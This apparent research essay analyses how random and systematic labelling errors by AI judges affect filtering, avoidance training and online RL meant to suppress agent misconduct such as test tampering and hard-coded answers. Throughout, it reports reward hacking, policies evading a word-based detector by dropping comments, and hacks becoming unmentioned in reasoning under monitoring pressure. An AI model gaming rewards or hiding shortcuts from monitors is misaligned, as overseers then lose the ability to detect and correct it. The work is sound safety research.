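A model has to learn something about a piece of text to make it unlikely, and it might then use that knowledge elsewhere. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) gives the example of an AI that exploits a bug in a company's code. The developers train against the exploit, the model memorises the bug in order to avoid it, and the bug later appears in code it writes in another context.

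Roger tested the idea with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and 2,560 random passwords. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a list of 26.

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to avoid the 2,560 listed passwords after "regular", showing it each one 60 times.
3. Further training rewarded it for writing 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while the training against all of them after "regular" continued.

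The remaining 5% of passwords served as the test because the model had been trained on them only as text to avoid. After "reverse", it gave each of their tokens an average probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected from guessing. This increase appeared consistently across eight runs, but not for random passwords that were not in its training data.

This proves that the leak is possible, but the conditions favoured it. The third stage directly rewarded the model for turning avoided text into produced text. The leak also required the two different prompt words and freezing half of the network in the second stage. It appeared only in some models, and only when the test passwords made up less than a quarter of the list. Even then, the model was only about seven times as likely as random guessing to produce a complete password, which is still a negligible chance for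 16 tokens. Roger reported results from the best point in the third stage, not from its end.

Later work has made the dependence on context look more important. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to produce insecure code. It seemed harmless on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled its training examples. This supports the concern about context, but because the model was not trained to avoid insecure code, the result does not show that avoidance training teaches the behaviour it targets.

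For test tampering, the added risk is probably small, because a capable coding model can already delete a test. The risk is greater for information the model could not otherwise have learned, such as a password in a log or an undiscovered weakness in the grader. Roger also points out that someone who can see the model's token probabilities could search for text with abnormally low probability. Developers can reduce both risks by replacing passwords and similar details with placeholders before training, since the policy can learn not to use a password without seeing the real one.

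## What random labelling errors do to the learned policy

Random errors are the simplest labelling errors to analyse. Errors are random here if every acceptable run has the same chance of a false alarm and every undesirable run has the same chance of a miss, though the two chances can differ. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey, calls this class-conditional noise and distinguishes it from noise in which the chance of an error also depends on the example.

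Real judges rarely make purely random errors. For example, a judge trained to catch test tampering will probably raise more false alarms on runs where the user asked for a test to be changed. Systematic errors like these do a different kind of damage, which the next section covers.

### Filtering

In the earlier log, where 500 of the 10,000 runs are undesirable, the policy trains after filtering on 9,025 acceptable runs and the 50 undesirable ones the judge missed.

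The false alarms do little harm here. They remove 5% of the acceptable runs at random, so the remaining runs still show the same acceptable behaviour in the same proportions. The misses do the damage. If m is the miss rate and F is the share of all runs that the judge flags, filtering multiplies the undesirable share of the training data by

m / (1 − F)

In the example the factor is 0.10 / 0.9075, or 0.11, which lowers the share of undesirable runs from 5% to 0.55%. The factor is below 1 exactly when the judge flags undesirable runs more often than acceptable ones. Even a judge that missed 80% of the undesirable runs would lower their share from 5% to 4.2%, if its false alarm rate were the same.

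These averages don't show how the policy behaves in situations that only undesirable runs reach, such as when the agent has just opened the answer key. Filtering removes nine tenths of the examples of such a situation, but the rest show the same actions in the same proportions. A policy that imitates them will reach the situation less often but behave just as badly when it does.

### Avoidance training

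Many avoidance methods compare how often an act occurs in the negative demonstrations with how often it occurs in the whole log. Let r be how many times as common the act is in truly undesirable runs as in all runs. An act with r = 1 is no evidence either way. If 5% of runs are undesirable, r can be at most 20, which is its value for an act that occurs only in undesirable runs.

The method sees the flagged set, though, and part of that set is acceptable. Let a be the prevalence and h the share of false alarms in the flagged set. Let B, G and U be how often the act occurs in undesirable, acceptable and all runs. Then

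U = a · B + (1 − a) · G

flagged = (1 − h) · B + h · G

The second line is where the assumption of random errors comes in, because it treats the false alarms as a fair sample of the acceptable runs and the correct flags as a fair sample of the undesirable ones. Solving the first line for G, putting the result into the second and dividing by U gives

measured ratio = h / (1 − a) + [1 − h / (1 − a)] · r

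This is a straight line in r. In the example, 475 of the 925 flagged runs are false alarms, so h is 51% and the slope is 0.46.

| Act | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs only in undesirable runs | 20 | 9.7 |
| Five times as common in undesirable runs | 5 | 2.8 |
| Equally common in both | 1 | 1 |
| Occurs only in acceptable runs | 0 | 0.54 |

The errors pull every ratio towards 1, but no two acts change places. With f for the false alarm rate, the slope can also be written as

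slope = a · (1 − m − f) / F

It is positive exactly when 1 − m is greater than f, again meaning that the judge flags undesirable runs more often than acceptable ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a related and broader result for classifiers. Noisy labels still rank examples correctly under many kinds of error, including some where the chance of an error varies between examples.

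A small slope still matters because it leaves less difference between harmful and harmless acts for training to use. In the next table, only the judge's error rates change.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flagged runs | False alarms among them | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 925 | 51% | 0.46 |
| 0% | 5% | 975 | 49% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 5% | 725 | 66% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 1% | 545 | 17% | 0.82 |
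| 90% | 0% | 50 | 0% | 1.00 |

Cutting the false alarm rate helps far more than catching every undesirable run, as it does for precision. The last judge misses nine undesirable runs in ten, but the runs it labels are still an undistorted sample of undesirable behaviour, although there are only 50 of them. When the labels are used for filtering instead, catching every undesirable run matters more than avoiding false alarms.

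Losses that directly lower the probability of flagged runs, such as trajectory classification, also raise the probability of unflagged runs. This log has 19 correctly labelled acceptable runs for every false alarm, so at the start of training, an act that occurs in all acceptable runs gets 19 pushes up for each push down. If the developer gives the flagged and unflagged sets equal total weight so that the larger one doesn't dominate, the ratio falls to about two to one.

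### Rare acts and the assumed share

The straight line describes averages over unlimited data. Suppose an act occurs in only one of the 10,000 runs, and that run is acceptable. The judge has a 5% chance of flagging the run. If it does, the act's measured ratio is 10.8, higher than the 9.7 for an act that occurs only in undesirable runs. Legitimate but unusual behaviour, such as deleting an outdated test on request, is most at risk of this error. A neural network treats similar acts alike, which should reduce the problem but could also spread the mistake to other acts.

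The other limit applies to methods that subtract undesirable behaviour from the whole log, such as discriminator weighting and SafeDICE. Up to a constant factor, they weight each act by 1 − q · ratio, where q is the assumed undesirable share. With perfect labels, the right q is the prevalence. With noisy labels, it is the prevalence divided by the precision, which in the example is 5% / 48.6%, or 10.3%. If a developer set q to the true prevalence of 5%, an act that occurs only in undesirable runs would keep 51% of its weight.

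With unlimited data, SafeDICE would estimate q at 10.3%, provided that some act occurs only in undesirable runs. With that value, the method recovers the acceptable behaviour exactly, even though half the flagged runs are mislabelled. Random errors can therefore be corrected in principle, but correcting them requires a good estimate of precision and enough data on every act that matters.

### Noisy rewards in online training

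Online training obeys a similar rule. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied models that learn from a checker's rewards when the checker makes random mistakes. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If p is the probability of a bad solution, their equation for its change during training is

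dp/dt = −η · [J / σ(p)] · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the training steps and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. J is the share of good solutions the checker rewards minus the share of bad ones it rewards. This equals 1 − m − f, the same quantity as in the slope. Gupta and Joshi note that this factor also appears in other work on noisy rewards.

Every other factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Bad solutions die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. As long as J is above zero, random errors in this model slow learning but don't change its outcome. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1.

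Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, flipping the true verdicts at random. They repeated each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The table gives their error rates in the terms used here, where a miss is a wrong solution that earns a reward.

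| J | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the equation predicts. Noisy training was still behind when the runs ended, so the results do not show that it eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse at J = −0.1 may also have another cause, since solutions that exceeded the length limit automatically received no reward.

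At J = 0.3, misses did more damage than false alarms. Rad and colleagues connect this with a prediction about the late stages of training, but by that prediction training with misses should have done better. The early stages explain the result better. Because 87% of solutions are wrong at the start, σ(p) is much larger when the errors are misses, and by the equation learning begins at less than half the speed it does with false alarms.

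Several of the assumptions behind this result fail in offline learning:

- The theory assumes fresh solutions from the current policy, and each one in the experiment got a newly drawn error. If the model repeats a bad solution a hundred times, the errors largely average out. A log contains each run once with one label, and further passes over the data repeat the same mistake.
- Online data change with the policy. If the model stops deleting tests and starts hard-coding answers, the checker gets to see that. An offline judge never does.
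- GRPO compares several solutions to one task, whereas many logs have a single run per task.
- The experiment had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

The missing penalty matters most, since offline methods usually keep the policy close to the data or to a reference policy. When Rad and colleagues add such a penalty to their equation, p no longer falls to zero but settles somewhere below the reference policy's rate of bad solutions. In general, the smaller J is, the closer p stays to that rate, so noise affects where p settles as well as how fast it gets there.

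### Experiments with added errors

Burnwal and colleagues tested the effect of false alarms offline. In the circling task, they replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of OSIL's 50 negative runs with runs drawn from the unlabelled set. OSIL's performance fell as the share rose, but with 20% replaced it still outperformed every competing method. They describe OSIL as robust to label noise.

OSIL may have coped because it only needs the negatives to be worse on average than the unlabelled runs. In their data, the negative runs had a mean cost of 248 and the unlabelled runs 130. Replacing half the negatives would lower their mean to about 189, still well above 130. Because the replacements came from the whole unlabelled set, the slope in this test is 1 − h. That gives 0.5 for the 50% condition, close to the 0.46 of the 10,000-run example.

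Replacing half the negatives also left only about 25 real ones, and OSIL did worse with fewer negatives even when the labels were right. The test therefore can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having fewer real negatives. It covers one task and does not vary how many undesirable trajectories the labeller misses.

Another experiment varied both kinds of error. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who stops a robot when it acts badly, and trained the robot to avoid being stopped. Their method, RIFT, also keeps the policy close to a prior policy that imitates demonstrations. The table shows how often the trained policy landed a simulated spacecraft successfully.

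| Probability of an error | Success with false alarms | Success with misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 98% | 78% | 98% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |

The false alarm column gives the chance of at least one wrong stop in a typical successful landing, while the miss column gives the chance of missing a single bad step. If a landing took 200 steps, a 90% chance of a false alarm per run would be only about 1.1% per step. A supervisor who misses 99% of bad steps still has a 39% chance of stopping a run with 50 bad steps. Neither column gives the error rates of a judge that labels whole runs.

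Pronovost and colleagues explain the difference by each error's effect on the data. A miss only weakens the average penalty for a bad step, but a false alarm ends the run, so the robot collects no data on what would have come next. A judge reading stored logs cannot end a run early, so this harm would not carry over to avoidance training. Rad and colleagues found that misses were worse, so there is probably no general ranking of the two errors.

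Much of RIFT's robustness seems to come from the prior policy. An earlier method without a prior policy succeeded only 66% of the time with no labelling errors, and its results varied widely once errors were added. In a separate test without added noise, Pronovost and colleagues gave RIFT a prior trained only on the interventions. That prior succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve on it.

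*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested how false warnings affect a language-model agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved through five small grid worlds with hidden hazards, received a warning after each dangerous step, and rewrote its own safety instructions after every three attempts. Gallego added false warnings to between 5% and 50% of the safe steps. The model's weights did not change and every dangerous step still produced a warning, so this is only indirect evidence about training a policy.

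With false warnings on half the safe steps, the average safety score was 85% of its value with accurate warnings, but the effect varied widely between worlds. Two worlds were unaffected at every noise level. In another, where the agent had to behave equally well with and without a supervisor, the score fell to 41% once false warnings reached 20% of safe steps.

The strangest result came from a world where the agent has to go round a track clockwise, which it normally did without any warnings. With false warnings on 5% of safe steps, its score fell to −50% of its score with accurate warnings, but it recovered at higher noise levels. The average over the five worlds was therefore at most 70% at the lowest noise level, lower than at the highest. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings mislead the agent, while many lead it to discount all warnings. With three repetitions per condition, the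 result could also be due to chance.

At higher noise levels, the agent wrote a rule to trust a warning only if at least two attempts produced it for the same action in the same place. This works because the errors are random and the situation repeats. It may not work on ordinary agent logs, where the same action may never occur twice in the same situation.

### Errors in real test suites

Artificial errors are random by design. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied errors already present in SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks whose hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models checked the tests, and a suspected error counted only if running code reproduced it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes, for example by requiring the exact wording of a warning that the task description never gave. Such rejections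 are called false alarms here. In a sample of fixes that passed the tests, at least 26% were wrong, and these count as misses.

The false alarms were far from random. Among the original training tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty.

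| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests for wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. The gains from individual runs overlapped between audited and original tasks on each benchmark, but when gains were averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on original tasks.

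Dropping the never-solved tasks did not achieve this, because most of their errors have no effect in GRPO. If the tests reject every solution, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Never-solved tasks with faulty tests supplied 11.1% of the groups of solutions but only 0.9% of the groups that affected training. The same errors would probably do more harm in offline training, where filtering would remove every correct fix for those tasks and avoidance training could treat the fixes as negative demonstrations.

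Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the scores. This is only weak evidence that missing wrong fixes is harmless, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model wrote fewer of them.

### Good results from wrong labels

An offline method can also look robust to labelling errors because it hardly depends on the labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards (all zero, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed). On several datasets for a one-legged hopping robot, the policies trained with wrong rewards often did better than plain imitation, and sometimes better than policies trained with the true rewards.

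The explanation has two parts. Offline reinforcement learning methods are usually pessimistic, which means that they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data do not cover. This gives the policy what Li and colleagues call a survival instinct, a tendency to stay in covered situations over the long run. In effect, the method solves

maximise the recorded reward, subject to staying within the data

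The other part of the explanation is that the hopping runs in the data ended when the robot fell, so the robot could stay within the data for long only by remaining upright. It therefore learned to hop safely from the constraint to stay within the data, whatever the rewards were.

The effect disappeared in data without this bias. Every run of a simulated running robot lasted 1,000 steps, so survival did not distinguish good runs from bad ones, and policies trained on this data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the data came from many different policies, because the learned policy could then behave in more ways while staying within the data, and some of those ways were bad.

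Coding logs might have the opposite bias, because an agent that solves its task stops early, while one that fails may continue until it runs out of steps. Whether a pessimistic method would then favour failed runs depends partly on how it treats the end of a successful run.

Li and colleagues also tried a form of filtering with perfect labels. They removed every step that had a safety cost and ran ordinary offline methods on the rest. These methods did about as well as the best specialised safe method on each task, except on circling tasks. But Li and colleagues' safety guarantee requires the data to cover only safe situations, and every unsafe run that the labeller misses could bring unsafe situations back into the data.

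A good final score alone is weak evidence that a method tolerates labelling errors. In the 10,000-run log, 95% of the runs are acceptable, so a policy that imitates all of them, whatever their labels, already behaves acceptably most of the time and would look robust to any amount of labelling error. The same caution applies to online training. Even random rewards improve some models' accuracy in maths, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues compared training sets with one another.

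Li and colleagues recommend training each offline method on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the data. A developer can test a judge's flags in the same way by shuffling them among the runs and training again. Shuffling keeps the number of flagged runs the same but makes J zero on average. If the policy trained on shuffled flags tampers with tests as rarely as the policy trained on the original flags, the judge's labels contributed nothing.

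## What systematic labelling errors do to the learned policy

A labelling error is systematic if its probability depends on some feature of the run, such as what the agent did or how it described its work. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way for checkers that reward answers.

Random labelling errors shrink the measured difference between good and bad behaviour without changing which ranks higher. Systematic errors can reverse that ranking, even if the judge's overall error rates stay the same.

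### False alarms on one kind of run

In the log of 10,000 runs, the judge flags 450 of the 500 undesirable runs and 475 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. Suppose that in 500 of the acceptable runs, the agent deleted files at the user's request, and that all 475 false alarms are among those runs. This could happen if nearly every deletion in the judge's training examples was unauthorised.

The miss rate is still 10%, the false alarm rate 5% and precision 49%. But the judge flags 95% of the proper deletions, compared with 90% of the undesirable runs. The table shows each kind of run's share of the flagged set divided by its share of the whole log, which is the ratio that many avoidance methods use.

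| Kind of run | Perfect labels | Random errors | All false alarms on deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 20 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Proper deletion | 0 | 0.54 | 10.3 |
| Other acceptable | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

By this measure, deleting files on request looks slightly worse than real misconduct.

The correction that works for random errors also fails. Precision has not changed, so using it to set the assumed undesirable share still gives 10.3%. At that value, undesirable runs get a weight of zero, as they should, but proper deletions get −0.06, which is also treated as zero in practice. The policy then has no examples of deleting files on request. Losses that push directly against flagged runs have the same problem. At the start of training, proper deletion gets 19 pushes down for each push up, compared with nine for undesirable behaviour.

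Filtering usually does less damage. It leaves 25 of the 500 proper deletions. If the recorded agent always carried out such requests, a policy that imitates those 25 runs can still learn to do so. But suppose the agent stopped and asked for confirmation in another 100 runs. Filtering then reduces deletions from 83% of the examples to 20%, and the new policy will usually stop and ask.

The worst case is when the undesirable runs are also file deletions, made without permission. The judge flags 90% of the unauthorised deletions and 95% of the authorised ones, so it is slightly worse than chance at the distinction that matters most. Over the whole log, the judge still looks accurate. In online experiments by Rad and colleagues, training collapsed when the checker favoured bad solutions by ten percentage points.

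### Misses of one kind

Suppose instead that the judge misses all 50 runs in which the agent hard-coded the expected answers, and catches the other 450 undesirable runs. After filtering, undesirable runs make up 0.55% of the training data, the same as with random misses. But filtering with random misses would have removed about nine tenths of each kind of bad behaviour, whereas here it removes no hard-coding. The share of runs with hard-coding rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.55%, because the set is smaller. A policy that imitates these runs will hard-code answers about as often as the old agent did.

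Avoidance training could make hard-coding more common, as in the earlier example with three possible actions, because the negative demonstrations contain none of it.

Concentrated misses can come from the labellers' definition. Jiang and colleagues trained several detectors on labels that counted a shortcut only if it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Where the agent could edit the tests, only 333 of the 2,478 shortcut attempts in the test set met that definition. The detectors ranked these successful shortcuts fairly well, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.99. On all shortcut attempts, their AUCs were between 0.13 and 0.65. All but one were below 0.5, so those detectors usually scored an attempt as less suspicious than an honest run. When the labels counted every attempt, the same detectors reached AUCs of at least 0.94. The gap was much smaller where the agent could not edit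 the tests, so a narrow definition does not always do this much harm.

### Does harm grow in proportion to the misses?

A policy trained on data in which 0.55% of runs are bad may behave badly more than 0.55% of the time, because training on narrow bad data can change a model's behaviour broadly, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In the forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on reward hacks that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the hacking spread, and a filtered log would contain a far smaller share of bad examples than the training data in these experiments.

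Experiments with smaller shares of bad training data have had mixed results. Dubiński and colleagues found that as little as 5% insecure code still led to harmful answers when the prompt resembled that code, so a low overall rate of bad behaviour can hide a high rate in particular situations.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues with a lower share of bad examples. Six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and then trained online. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Without the first stage, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance levelled off instead of collapsing. The bad examples may therefore have made hacking more severe, but the experiment included too few models to show that the examples made it more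 common. The collapse also happened during online training, which can strengthen a habit that earns rewards.

Harm grew more steadily in a study by Zhu and Kang, also described by Gupta and Joshi. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers in maths problems with wrong answers that the model had produced. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The drop was roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels, though somewhat larger than proportional at 10%. A method designed to correct for noisy labels did not help, even when given the true error rates.

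If the judge and the agent come from the same model, the judge may accept exactly the errors the agent tends to make. This is a realistic risk for this proposal, and Martin and Roger's self-labelling loop has the same weakness.

These experiments do not settle what happens at 0.55%, so the developer still has to test the policy in situations where misses are likely.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

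Online training can make a rare error common, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. Their checker rewarded every correct answer, but also any answer containing a chosen word, so its only errors were wrong answers it failed to flag. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

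The outputs explain the difference. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and invented the program's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in Sₜ

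Sₜ is the set of outputs containing the trigger, and A*(y) is how far an output's correct reward lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. If the model gets 20% of problems right, A* is 2 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If only 5% of the outputs containing the trigger are right, C is 0.05 · 2 − 0.95 · 0.5, or about −0.38. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse when C was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to die out.

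The error rate alone did not predict how well training went. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at the start. Training with the one-sided checker still went worse, especially for the larger model, probably because it steadily pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low.

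Systematic false alarms were much less harmful in these experiments. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both learned more slowly but kept improving. They could do so because there was another way to do the task that the checker accepted. An agent asked to delete a file has no such alternative. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there and can at best stop improving. Avoidance training on a log can be worse, because it actively makes the rejected behaviour less likely.

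### Is there a safe level of accuracy?

Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Those figures come from *VerifyBench*, in which Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with four language models as judges. On a benchmark of 2,000 answers, half of them correct, the judges were right 61%, 81%, 92% and 95% of the time. No judge had an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range, or the result could depend on something other than accuracy.

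The judges were also given the correct answer. Without it, accuracy fell from 92% to 74% for one judge and from 81% to 62% for another. A judge reading agent logs usually has no reference answer, so its accuracy is not directly comparable to the 92% and 81% figures.

The file-deletion example shows why no single accuracy threshold is safe. That judge labels 94.75% of the log correctly, which is above the higher of the two figures, but avoidance training on its labels would still teach the policy not to delete files even when a user asks.

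### Repeated rounds

Training on a fixed log limits how far the policy can exploit the judge's errors, because the judge labels every run before training starts. The policy cannot try new outputs and learn which ones the judge fails to flag. Undesirable behaviour that the judge misses can affect training only if it already appeared in the old agent's runs. Concentrated errors still cause the damage described above, but the policy cannot earn reward by producing more of them.

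This protection weakens if the developer runs the new policy, collects its runs, labels them with the same judge and trains again. Each round then favours whatever the judge misses. Suppose filtering keeps a share k of the runs with hard-coded answers and a share g of the acceptable runs. If each policy behaves exactly like its training data, then after n rounds

odds of hard-coding = starting odds · (k / g)ⁿ

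In the example with concentrated misses, k is 1 and g is 0.95, so the odds grow by about 5% a round. They grow much faster if the developer also keeps only the runs that pass their tests. The last column shows this case, assuming that hard-coded solutions always pass and honest ones pass 60% of the time, which lowers g to 0.57.

| Rounds | Share hard-coded, judge only | Share hard-coded, judge and tests |
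|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 59% |

The pass rates are invented, and cheating does not always help a run pass. In the Qwen Team's logs, runs that tampered with tests passed less often than average, so selecting for passing runs would have reduced tampering. The danger comes from undesirable behaviour that both the judge and the tests accept.

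Concentrated false alarms compound even faster. Filtering reduces the proper deletions from 5% of runs to 0.28% after one round and to one or two runs in 10,000 after two rounds.

Jiang and colleagues observed a policy adapting to a detector during online training. They trained a coding agent under instructions that permitted shortcuts, and reduced its reward when a detector flagged its solution. One detector used only the words in the code. By step 240, its AUC on the policy's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The policy had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and 339 of the 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5. Shortcuts were back to 46% of the passing solutions.

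Other detectors kept working. With a strong penalty based on the agent's internal activations, shortcuts fell from between 82% and 91% of passing solutions to between 1% and 5%. Within 240 steps, the agent had not evaded a detector based on the code's structure and literal values either. The word-based detector was probably the easiest to evade because the agent could change its comments without changing what the code did. Those runs lasted at most 360 steps, and Jiang and colleagues warn that longer training or stronger policies might defeat the detectors that kept working.

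### When the written reasoning changes

Judges that read an agent's reasoning face a similar problem, because the agent can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Still, *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that adding a monitor of the agent's reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was light.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure on the reasoning made hacking harder to see. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure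 on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The 61% describes wording, not the fall in the number of hacks that the model mentioned. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46.

Filtering a log puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, but it can still favour silent hacks. Suppose that 11.2% of the hacks in a log are silent, and that the judge catches 62% of those and 82% of the others, the rates that Bercovich and colleagues measured with and without rewritten reasoning. If we again assume that each policy behaves like its training data, the silent share of the remaining hacks would be 21% after one round of filtering and 36% after two. The total number of hacks would fall sharply,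 but those left would be harder, on average, for this kind of judge to find.

### Measuring errors by kind of behaviour

Concentrated false alarms are fairly easy to find, because the flagged set is small and the errors look alike. In the deletion example, about 15 of 30 randomly sampled flagged runs would be proper deletions. The developer could then exclude every run with a requested deletion from the negative demonstrations unless a person had confirmed the flag. This rule would remove all 475 false alarms. No such rule exists for random errors, so a systematic error can be easier to correct once someone has noticed it.

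To find these errors before training, developers can group labelled runs by task and main action, then calculate both error rates for each group. A random sample of 200 acceptable runs would include about ten proper deletions, enough to reveal a judge that flags nearly all of them.

Audits of test suites suggest this can work in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by C. Zhang of programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang predicted where the tests would reward wrong code by examining 16 solutions per task. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded solutions.

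Concentrated misses are harder to find. The 50 missed runs are among 9,075 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 600 unflagged runs would contain only about three. A developer who recognises what those three have in common can search the log for more. The audit that added 8,413 undesirable runs to Jiang and colleagues' data worked in a similar way.

The groups also need to include behaviour missing from the judge's training data. When Jiang and colleagues left one family of shortcuts at a time out of training, their detectors had an AUC of 0.99 on unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution code, but only 0.76 to 0.82 on test tampering. Averaging the two results would hide the weaker one, and averaging would also hide the other transfer failures of fine-tuned judges.

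### Other judges and new labels

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

When the correlation ρ between judges' errors is about 0.44, nine judges provide only as much information as two independent ones. If every judge learned from the same examples, in which deletion was nearly always misconduct, adding more judges would not prevent legitimate deletions from being labelled as misconduct. The judges should therefore differ in their training examples and, if possible, in the evidence they read. Wang and colleagues' comparison of two judges on phone tasks showed that the overlap in errors is not always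 large.

It also helps to keep one judge out of training and use it only for checking. When the policy in Jiang and colleagues' experiment evaded the word-based detector, an activation-based detector not used in that training run still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Once a developer uses the held-out judge to select training data, later policies can drift towards its blind spots too.

New human labels in each round are the most direct remedy, because they do not depend on any model's judgement. Egashira and colleagues tested a comparable fix, replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was usually enough to repair the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on half the steps, and in most cases the model still produced the trigger, but now with correct reasoning. Labelling that many agent runs by hand would be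 expensive, though a developer who trains offline can correct a bad label before training on it.

Which examples get correct labels may matter as much as how many do. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by L. Wang and colleagues of models that train on their own majority answers. Obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. For agent logs, good candidates are runs on which two judges disagree and runs showing kinds of behaviour that have become more common since the last round. The sample should also include some random runs, to catch mistakes that both judges share.

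Retraining the judge on its known mistakes also reduces its errors but does not eliminate them. T.-L. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, searched for short texts that made a judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to resist them. The average number of wrong approvals during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other texts that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A developer who repeats the cycle therefore has to remeasure the judge's errors on each new policy's runs before using the judge's labels.
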